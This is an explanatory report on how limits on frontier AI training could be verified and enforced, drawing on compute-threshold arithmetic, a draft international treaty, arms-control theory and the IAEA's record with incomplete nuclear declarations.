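# Enforcing limits on AI development: monitoring, whistleblowing and the record of other dual-use technologies

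## What enforcing a limit on AI development involves

Enforcing a limit on AI development means checking whether the companies and states it binds are complying, and acting when they are not. A limit here is any rule that forbids, caps or attaches conditions to part of the work of building AI, such as a ban on training a model with more than a set amount of computation, or a requirement to get a licence before doing so. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both ordinary civilian uses and dangerous or prohibited ones. Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear material, pathogens and industrial chemicals, and there too they relied heavily on self-reports, the information that a company or state supplies about its own activities. The central difficulty of enforcement is knowing how far to trust these reports.

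### How a frontier model is made

The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers, and laws define them by the computation they use and sometimes by their revenue. They buy or rent AI chips, specialised processors that only a few factories in the world can make, and run tens of thousands of them in a data centre that draws as much power as a town. During a training run, which lasts weeks or months, the chips process large amounts of text, images and code, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model (its weights) until its predictions improve. Further rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks. The resulting file of weights costs a lot to produce but is easy to copy, so a breach of a limit can be hard to undo.

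Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a duty or prohibition applies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of that year's most powerful models at about 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, and developers have since gone well past that. After training, the developer tests the model, uses it internally and usually releases it. Internal use matters more than it once did because staff now use unreleased models to write code and run experiments for the next ones.

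A limit can apply at any of these points. A government can restrict the sale of chips, cap the size of a data centre, require a licence for large training runs, block a release or make a company wait before using a new model in its own research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, lists "speed limits" among his proposals for legislation (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He has in mind an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026)) suggests closer to nine months.

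Choosing where to apply a limit involves a trade-off. Inspectors can count chips and visit buildings, but a cap on either also restricts harmless work. A company's internal use of AI is much closer to the danger that worries Amodei, but it leaves almost no trace outside the company.

### From the rule to the response

Enforcing a limit on AI development has seven steps: defining the limit, requiring declarations, checking them, searching for anything undeclared, hearing from insiders, judging whether a breach took place, and responding. We illustrate these steps with an invented company, Brockway.

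Suppose the law in Brockway's country forbids any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence. Brockway wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and expects a refusal, so it does not apply. It has 50,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run passes the 10²⁶ threshold after 58 days and finishes after 174.

Whether Brockway has broken the law depends first on how the limit is worded. If it counts only uninterrupted runs, the company can stop on day 57, save the weights, and legally continue training from them the next morning as a "new" run. The drafters could address this by counting all the training that goes into one model.

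Under the law, Brockway must also file a quarterly declaration (a formal self-report required by law or treaty) listing its data centres, chips and large training runs. It truthfully lists two data centres and several small runs, but omits a third site, which it rents through a shell company, and the large run under way there.

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that had to be declared. Brockway's declaration is correct but incomplete. To test correctness, an inspector visits a listed item, such as a chip, and can confirm that it is where the company said it was. To test completeness, an inspector has to search a whole country for unlisted items that may not exist. That search has no natural end, because no number of visits can confirm that there are no other chips.

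Requiring a declaration is useful even when a company is willing to lie, because it puts the company's claim on record. Anyone who later finds Brockway's third site has proof that the declaration was false, and doesn't first need to establish what the chips there were doing.

Next, officials verify what Brockway declared. Verification means judging whether a party is complying by using evidence that the party does not control. The officials visit the two listed sites, match the identifiers on the chips against the inventory, compare activity logs with the declared runs, and find no discrepancies. Monitoring, the continuing collection of information about a regulated activity, would also find nothing if it covered only those two sites. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside the company, would have a fair chance of noticing that half the research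 staff are working on an undeclared model.

The search for undeclared activity starts with evidence from outside the company. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the third site needs about 70 megawatts, and the electricity supplier will know that. Customs records may show that more chips were imported than the country's developers have declared in total. None of this proves a forbidden training run, since a company can use the same chips and power to serve an existing model to customers.

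An engineer at the third site knows what the power is for, which the meter readings don't show. If she reports it to someone able to act on it, she is a whistleblower. Wasil and colleagues point out that rewards for informants may not be enough, because a determined violator can physically or digitally cut staff off from the authority. They suggest regular in-person interviews, which give employees a chance to speak without having to seek one out.

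The authority then has to judge whether Brockway broke the limit. Brockway will have an explanation, so the authority needs a rule for how much proof is enough and a person entitled to decide. It also needs to be quick. On day 100 it can still order Brockway to stop a run that is over the limit but unfinished. After day 174 the weights exist, copies of them may be anywhere, and a fine punishes the company without removing the model. Wasil and colleagues ask for "early" warnings, meaning warnings that come before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. Brockway's run ends 116 days after it crosses the limit, and the suspicion, the visit, the interview and the hearing all have to fit into that time.

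### Overseeing companies and overseeing states

The government with authority over Brockway can pass laws without the company's consent, search its premises, compel its staff to testify and seize its equipment. Lifland and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, think that the US government could make American companies slow down today "with essentially no further preparation". They put their proposals together in about a week and call them tentative, but this claim is believable as far as legal power over companies is concerned.

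The weaker part of enforcement is knowing what companies are doing. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no disclosure requirement covers most of the information that would reveal how far companies have automated their own research. US officials have at least noticed the problem. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said in October 2026 that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk.

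If a state were in Brockway's place, the third site would belong to its army or to a company it had decided not to inspect. Inspectors could enter only with the state's permission, and it would have military as well as commercial secrets to protect. It might accept managed access, which is inspection under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to compliance, but those restrictions could also help it hide violations. The engineer who talks would risk a charge of treason. No court would have authority over the state. Other states could impose sanctions, or they could respond by dropping their own restraint, which would end the limit. A government that expects others to cheat also has a reason to cheat first.

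Oversight of companies and oversight between states still depend on each other. A state that promises to keep its developers below a threshold can keep that promise only if it knows what they are doing, so every country that signed an AI treaty would need something like the Brockway procedure.

### Three classes of verification method

Wasil and colleagues collected ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres, and sorted them by whose agreement each one needs.

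| Class | Methods | Whose agreement it needs | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Satellite and infrared imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Nobody's in the suspected state | Underground sites, a data centre inside a power plant, shell companies, older or home-made chips, a very small staff |
| Access | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | The suspected state's | Hidden hardware or code, doctored logs, finishing the work in an organisation not registered as an AI developer |
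| Hardware | Chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden uses | That of the states and firms that make the chips | Altered chips or firmware, false locations, training methods that spread the work out |

The paper calls the no-access class "national technical means", an arms control term for satellites, sensors and other tools that a state uses to observe another without entering its territory. It extends the term to include informants and bank records. These methods are best at finding large objects. Chips give off heat that is hard to mask, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already uses satellite images to assess what states tell it. But if Brockway had done its forbidden run inside one of its declared buildings, an image of the roof would have looked the same as before. The paper acknowledges that these methods have little power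 against software-level violations.

Inspectors inside a data centre can learn more, but Wasil and colleagues note that a visit will probably expose a forbidden training run only if the chips keep logs of their activity. Inspections therefore depend in part on the hardware class, which is the least developed of the three. Millions of chips without reporting mechanisms are already in circulation, and states would have to retrofit them or wait for them to go out of use. The closest precedent in the paper is a line of Nvidia graphics cards whose firmware could detect when the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, a much narrower task than recognising a training run.

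The methods are meant to cover one another's gaps, which is plausible, but the paper relies on a reading of the literature and informal conversations with experts. It leaves for future work an exercise in which one team tries to hide a data centre and another tries to find it, so detection rates can't be derived from its table. The ten methods also cover only training and data centres. They largely leave out rules on how a company uses a finished model, such as Amodei's waiting period, and the question of what to do with a violator.

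### The dispute over limits, and where it stands

In December 2026 a law like the one that Brockway broke is still hypothetical. Some American states require frontier developers to report on risks, leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September, and Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk. Anthropic has put off the training of its next model by at least six weeks, a step that Amodei presents as an experiment and not a permanent commitment, Diario TI reports. The US government has intervened more forcefully over finished models: Anthropic suspended two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). But no binding cap on how much computation a developer may use, or how capable a model it may train, appears to be in force anywhere. (That is a claim about completeness, and as hard to prove as any other.)

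The case for limits starts from the automation of AI research. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies warned that capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, while competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked for the tools to slow down but did not call for a pause. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down now. He reasoned that current models are advanced enough to learn from and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

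The Trump administration responds that rivals would carry on. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that the president said "Whoever wins AI wins" the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and that he did not want to give up the American lead over China. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, added that companies worried about their own models are free to slow down on their own, and that their call for rules looks like an attempt to hobble newer competitors.

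The two camps are closer on China than this suggests. Amodei also rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The risk that a rival will get ahead is a strong argument against a limit that binds only one country, but a much weaker one against a limit that binds both, provided each can tell whether the other is complying. Lifland and colleagues think that even a purely American slowdown would hold China back somewhat, because the models Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less capable, but they don't estimate by how much. Better verification would not answer Sacks's objection, which is about who writes the rules and who profits from them. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they want the United States to speed up work on verification technology anyway, so that parties who distrust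 each other could make an agreement if they came to want one.

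## Writing a limit that can be checked

Anyone who drafts a limit on AI has to choose something to count, and inspectors will later have to find whatever was chosen. Brockway could exploit a law that counted only uninterrupted runs, and a better definition would have prevented that. But even a well-defined limit will fail if people outside the company cannot see the thing being limited.

### What a limit can count

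The number of chips that a developer keeps together is the easiest quantity to observe, because a large cluster needs a large building and a lot of electricity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how small a cluster can be before it becomes hard to detect in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race towards AI far more capable than people. They measure clusters in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. They think that clusters of 100,000 are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are informed guesses, and even an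 exact count would not show what the chips were doing.

Training computation is a closer measure of the danger, since more of it has generally produced more capable models. To check it, an outsider has to know how many chips were used, how fast they are, how long they ran, and how much of that time went into training rather than serving customers. Manufacturers publish the speeds, but the rest has to come from site visits and logs, so the inspector's access limits how accurate the measurement can be.

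Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they settle for limiting computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing the finished model is too late if its mere existence is dangerous. The bounds on capability growth in the proposed SAFE AI Act would face the same problem. Also, while a good test result proves that a model has an ability, a poor one may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly.

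Checking a limit on certain kinds of research requires outsiders to find out what people are working on. A new training method starts as an idea, and its inventor may be able to test it on a few chips, so inspectors would have to rely mostly on interviews, intelligence and informants. Their task is easier because few people have the skills to advance frontier AI, likely thousands or tens of thousands by Scher and colleagues' estimate. But forbidden research is much harder to define than a numerical limit.

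The pace of automated research is the hardest thing to observe. To enforce a waiting period like Amodei's, an inspector would need to know what day a model was ready and what day it first helped to build its successor. Neither date is clear-cut, because developers keep training a model while their staff are already trying it out. From outside, chips that run a model for researchers look the same as chips that run it for customers. Scher and colleagues judge it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing forbidden work.

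### How long a forbidden run takes

A compute threshold becomes useful to inspectors once they can turn it into days:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves. A reasonable figure is 40%, because chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each would take about 289 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would take about 29 days.

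Inspectors who know only how many chips a site has and when they were installed can sometimes rule out a violation. Even at full speed, which no real run reaches, 10,000 such chips would need 116 days to get to 10²⁶ FLOP. If the owner installed them three months ago, the site cannot have crossed the threshold by itself. After a year, the same calculation can't rule out a violation, because the chips have had time for a forbidden run as well as permitted work. Inspectors then need to know what the chips were used for.

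The format of the numbers affects how operations should be counted. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a law that counted in 16-bit equivalents would let a developer halve its total by using 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

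### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and includes a factor of six as well to show how much the results depend on the assumed rate.

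| Years from now | FLOP needed, threefold gain | Days on 10,000 chips | FLOP needed, sixfold gain | Days on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 | 10²⁶ | 289 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 |

Suppose a government sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP to keep this capability out of reach. At the threefold rate, a developer can achieve it two years later with a ninth of the computation and without needing a licence. By then, the threshold forbids only considerably more capable models.

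The government could cut the threshold every year to keep up. Each cut would bring smaller companies and university laboratories under the rule, and inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters. If they began by registering every group of more than 16 H100s, after three years of threefold annual cuts they would have to register anything above 0.6 of one H100. Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

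The average rate of decline also leaves out sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to around two years' progress. With a steady threefold decline, regulators would have plenty of notice that their threshold was failing, but they might have very little if there were another jump of that size.

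### Borrowing the nuclear inspectors' yardstick

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to decide how much missing nuclear material matters and how soon its inspectors must notice. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. The time allowed for detection depends on how fast a state could turn the material into a weapon. Separated plutonium needs only days or weeks of further work, so the agency aims to detect its loss within about a month. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

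An AI equivalent follows from the formula above. The forbidden product is a training run of a certain size, and the significant quantity is the number of undeclared chips that could finish it before inspectors are due to notice:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (detection time × operations per second × utilisation)

With a detection time of 30 days and the chips used above, the significant quantity is about 96,000 chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about 960 for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues guess that a hidden site with 96,000 chips would be among the hardest AI infrastructure to conceal, but at around 960 chips they are no longer sure that intelligence services would find it. A government that trusts nobody's declarations could therefore put some faith in a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and much less in one of 10²⁴.

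That faith would not last. At the threefold rate, the number of chips needed for the same capability would fall by two thirds every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. A limit that 96,000 chips endanger today would be endangered by about 1,200 in four years.

Another difference makes timing more important for AI. An inspector who weighs a store of plutonium in June can discover that some of it went missing in March, but counting chips in June won't reveal that they were used for a forbidden training run in March. The only evidence would be a trustworthy record of how the chips were used, if someone kept one, and the file of model weights, which the violator will have hidden.

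### Seeing enough without seeing too much

This kind of checking is harder for some technologies than for others. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe trace the difference to two properties, and an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks applies their work to AI. The first property, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell the forbidden use from the permitted one, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second, integration, is how widely the technology is used across the rest of the economy and the armed forces, and it determines how much else inspectors will see. A missile in a fixed silo is easy to distinguish because the silo is large, immobile and looks like little else. Biotechnology is difficult on both counts, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets.

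War on the Rocks places frontier computing uneasily between missile silos and fermenters. A training cluster is fairly easy to find, but the same cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and the military. How hard a limit is to check therefore depends largely on which limit the drafters choose. Checking a cap on cluster size is somewhat like counting silos, while checking a ban on certain research is closer to inspecting a fermenter, because inspectors have to establish what the equipment is being used for.

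Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why looking closely is a problem in itself. In their model one state may arm in secret, and another monitors it and can respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. Leaving aside the cost of arming and the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps its promise if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit from the deal that the cheater would forfeit, and G is what it would gain from arming successfully, compared with being caught. In an invented case where G is four times S, monitoring has to catch one attempt in three if λ is 10%, and three in four if λ is 20%. In AI, λ rises whenever a would-be violator gets more chips or a more efficient training method, so the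 same progress that makes a fixed threshold outdated also requires inspectors to catch a larger share of attempts.

A state can accept only so much inspection. Inspectors who come to check for forbidden weapons also learn where the permitted ones are and how well they work. Past some point, the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state fears exposure. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no deal is possible, even when both sides would be better off with one.

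Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build one and usually did so in the open. They failed to limit air forces, because factories for civilian aircraft could switch quickly to bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the same office was responsible for hiding them, and American intelligence had used earlier inspections to contact people plotting against Saddam. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt. These cases show that a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating, though they don't prove that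 fear of exposure is the main reason for every failed negotiation, and other factors were involved, especially in Iraq.

American and Soviet negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles dropped a proposal for inspections anywhere at any time. Instead, they installed a sensor at one missile factory that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. War on the Rocks calls the equivalent property in AI monitoring "filterability", meaning that the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the system collected and kept. Chips that cryptographically attest to their own use might eventually do this, but whether any such system would withstand a hostile state is still conjecture.

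Inspecting a data centre raises the same problem as inspecting the aircraft factories and the palaces. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor may ask about chip numbers, connections, network traffic and the training job itself. The answers also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and how a leading company organises its most valuable process. Better AI makes monitoring more effective but also more intrusive, according to War on the Rocks, because software that detects a forbidden run in the data can also work out a laboratory's research schedule. A state that agrees to hand over modest records today has to consider what a much better system might extract from them in five years.

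No technical method can determine how much uncertainty is tolerable. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections would have given some assurance because seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the one category that called for intrusive inspection.

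The drafters of an AI limit could do the same and restrict only the very largest runs. War on the Rocks discusses a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large runs without capping them, so that neither is taken by surprise. Even that requires both governments to want advance warning, and one that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent dominance has no reason to warn its rival.

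### A worked specimen: MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, by contrast, want to prevent superintelligence altogether. They define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they set their thresholds low enough to leave a margin for error. The last column uses their assumptions of 16 H100s working with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation.

| Training computation | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
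|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior report and approval by inspectors | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model made before the agreement | Forbidden | More than 73 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than 2 years |

The upper limit was already below the frontier when they proposed it. They count between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because anyone can download the weights of many of these models, the draft does not ban using them, only large amounts of further training. It does not specify whether several smaller runs on one model count together, the same ambiguity that Brockway exploited, but each run above 10²² FLOP would need approval from inspectors, who could refuse.

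Under the proposal, every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. To stop owners from splitting a cluster on paper, the definition covers chips in the same place, chips joined by connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, and chips that work together on one task. A forbidden training run on 16 H100s would be impractically slow, and the limit is high enough to leave hobbyists alone. But clusters this small are far below the size that satellites can find. On the proposal's own assumptions, about 130 hidden H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP between two updates of the register. The proposal describes enforcement at this level as challenging, and relies on sales records,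 compulsory reporting, police work and whistleblowers to find clusters that satellites would miss.

The draft also restricts research, including research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient chips, and ways of spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques from an approved list, and an unknown technique in the code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

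Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it because capability comes from both computation and algorithms, so developers limited in one can advance through the other. The threefold gain supports their argument, at least for an agreement that has to last for decades. The alternative would be to keep lowering the thresholds, which their own rules make difficult. The head of the treaty's technical body can change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. However, the research ban makes the chip rules depend on the least observable limit in the agreement. If research continues despite the ban, even 16 H100s will eventually become dangerous.

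Some critics would put less effort into finding existing chips, because new and better ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Other critics would continue AI development now and stop later. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can tell when the dangerous point is near, and that once a dangerous model has been trained, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is more invasive. They also address the objection that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They suggest narrow powers and shared international control as safeguards, and respond that the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only to readers who already expect superintelligence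 soon.

Exposure of secrets is a more serious problem for the draft than these exchanges suggest. A developer that wants to train a model above 10²² FLOP has to give the technical body supervised access to all its code and data, and inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve the run in person. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, states reject this kind of access. A halt would reduce the commercial value of the secrets, but they would still be valuable to a government that planned to break the agreement. The draft allows lighter physical access and more automated checks at military and intelligence sites, which makes the deal easier to sign but also makes those sites an obvious place to cheat.

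Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, but argue that it would appear if leaders understood the danger. Delay also makes the technical task larger. The draft lets people keep running existing models because they judged that, in August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to do much towards building superintelligence. Frontier companies now use unreleased models in their own research, so a government that adopted the draft would have to control that use as well, and Scher and colleagues say they do not know how hard it would be to monitor.

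## Checking states' declarations: the nuclear record

Any register of chips, including the one in the MIRI draft, would start from what the owners choose to report. Governments have the most experience checking such reports in the nuclear field. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to make any and agreed to let the IAEA check. The agency's inspectors have become very good at telling whether a declaration is correct but have had much more trouble telling whether it is complete, and most of the serious deceptions have been omissions.

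### How inspectors check a declaration

The state first lists every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, ore mills and some waste sites, and gives the IAEA the design of each one. Operators keep accounts of the uranium and plutonium that enter, leave and remain at each facility, and the government sends the figures to the IAEA. The IAEA received almost a million of these entries in 2014 (IAEA, 2015).

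Inspectors then carry out what the IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens to a bank audit. They compare the plant's books with the state's reports and check that the material is in the building. They also check that the building still matches its declared design. Inspectors make some visits at random and schedule others at intervals of one, three or twelve months, based on the agency's detection times. These intervals appear in Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a study of how well nuclear inspection has worked and what an AI treaty could borrow from it.

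Nobody can measure every gram in a large store, so the inspectors take a random sample. If a store has N containers, a state has tampered with d of them and the inspectors measure n, then

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵈ

Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and the state wants 8 kilograms, the significant quantity. If it empties four cans, the inspectors have to check about 88 of the 200 for a 90% chance of finding an empty one, which is easy to recognise by its weight. If the state instead takes 100 grams from each of 80 cans, checking six is enough, but the inspectors have to notice that a can is 5% short. Methods such as radiation measurement have an uncertainty of 1 to 10%, according to Nuclear Engineering International, while laboratory analysis of a sample has an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1%. The agency therefore makes quick checks on many containers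 and precise ones on a few. For the most sensitive material, it aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95%, Baker reports.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If a seal is intact and the camera has recorded nobody opening the vault, the last count still holds and they don't need to repeat it. They call this continuity of knowledge. If it is lost, they have to count again, and they can't determine from the new count alone where any missing material went. In one year during the Covid-19 pandemic, the IAEA had 25,600 seals in place and maintained 1,414 cameras.

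Environmental sampling can expose nuclear activities that don't appear in the accounting records. An inspector wipes a cloth over a surface, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material. Centrifuges, which enrich uranium by concentrating the isotope useful in bombs, scatter particles whose composition shows how far the uranium was enriched. If a plant's operator has declared only reactor fuel and the cloth picks up particles close to bomb grade, the operator has to explain them.

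Each year the IAEA compares all it has learned about a state with what the state declared and draws a conclusion, according to its *Safeguards explained*. Baker puts the cost of verification in 2022 at about $150 million, which is small compared with the price of a large AI data centre.

### Why secret plants went unnoticed

This system has an excellent record of checking that declarations are correct. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard contract between the IAEA and an NPT state without nuclear weapons. Iraq came closest. After invading Kuwait, it planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but gave up when coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed.

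Inspectors were less able to check whether a declaration was complete. The standard agreement covers all the nuclear material in a country, including any that the government has hidden, but before the 1990s the inspectors mostly worked at declared sites. They could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but in practice governments thought this appropriate only when the agency already had credible evidence of a violation, and the agency would have needed the inspection to get that evidence. The agency did not yet use satellite images, and it did not start taking environmental samples until after the Iraqi programme was discovered.

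Baker collects several explanations for why the negotiators left such a large gap. They expected national intelligence services to find secret plants and report them. They thought that most countries could not build a complete fuel cycle on their own, and that no government would let inspectors move freely through its territory. They also knew of no good method for finding undeclared plants. Baker warns that the experts who offer these explanations cite little evidence. Iraq showed that the trust in intelligence services was misplaced, and the other assumptions became less true as technology spread and states got used to inspection.

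### Eight incomplete declarations

The table gives the best-known cases. The gap runs from the start of the undeclared work until it became public.

| Case | What the state had declared | What was true | Gap | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Research reactors and their fuel | A large secret enrichment programme, partly in buildings next to declared ones | About 10 years | War, then inspectors with special powers |
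| North Korea, 1992 | About 90 grams of plutonium, separated in one operation | Several operations, total unknown | About 3 years | Inspectors' chemical analysis |
| South Africa, 1993 | Its enriched uranium, on joining the NPT in 1991 | It had built six bombs and dismantled them before joining | About 15 years | The state itself |
| Iran (Natanz), 2002 | A power reactor project and research sites | A large enrichment plant under construction, after secret research since 1985 | About 17 years | Exiles, and probably US intelligence before them |
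| Libya, 2003 | A research reactor | Centrifuges and a bomb design bought on the black market | About 20 years | Intelligence on suppliers and an intercepted shipment, then the state |
| South Korea, 2004 | Civilian reactors and research | Experiments that separated 0.7 grams of plutonium and enriched 0.2 grams of uranium | 22 years and 4 years | The state itself, under stronger inspection rules |
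| Syria, 2007 | A small research reactor | Very likely a second, secret reactor | At least 5 years | Intelligence and an Israeli air strike |
| Iran (Fordow), 2009 | The plant at Natanz | A second enrichment plant, inside a mountain | At least 2 years | Western intelligence, just after a letter from Iran |

These cases differ a lot in seriousness. South Africa was outside the NPT while it built its bombs, so it had no duty to declare them. South Korea's quantities were thousands of times too small for a weapon. Natanz had not yet received any nuclear material in 2002, and the older rules required a state to report a new plant only six months before the material arrived. Iran's clearer violation was its earlier secret work with uranium.

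North Korea is the only case in the table that inspectors uncovered through their own measurements. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so chemists can estimate when someone last purified it. Samples of the declared material pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991, not the single one in 1990 that North Korea had reported. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. American intelligence then directed them to suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused them entry. Early detection did not stop North Korea from later leaving the treaty and building nuclear weapons.

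South Africa is the best example of checking that a state's declaration was complete. The agency had to establish that no bomb uranium remained hidden. Inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to reconstruct how much it could have produced, and compared that with the declared stock. The figures did not match exactly at first, but after further study the agency judged them consistent. The check depended on a government that wanted to pass, since a state still hiding something would not have been so helpful. South Africa had offered access to any place the inspectors asked to see, within reason, and its technicians answered questions about old logbooks.

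Most of the other discoveries began with intelligence services. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three, the agency learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence tips, and in Iraq it was using special powers the Security Council had granted after a war. The agency's ordinary procedures started none of the four investigations. Baker finds compelling the argument that American intelligence told the agency about Natanz before exiles, who usually get the credit, revealed it.

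The inspectors were still useful once a tip arrived. Governments can dismiss an accusation from another country's spies more easily than a laboratory result from an international agency. The duty to declare also gave inspectors statements to check. Syria told the agency that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms. But the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor was destroyed. In 2011, nearly four years after the air strike, the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

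### What the Additional Protocol changed

Governments concluded from the cases of Iraq, South Africa and North Korea that inspectors needed more tools, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can add to its safeguards agreement.

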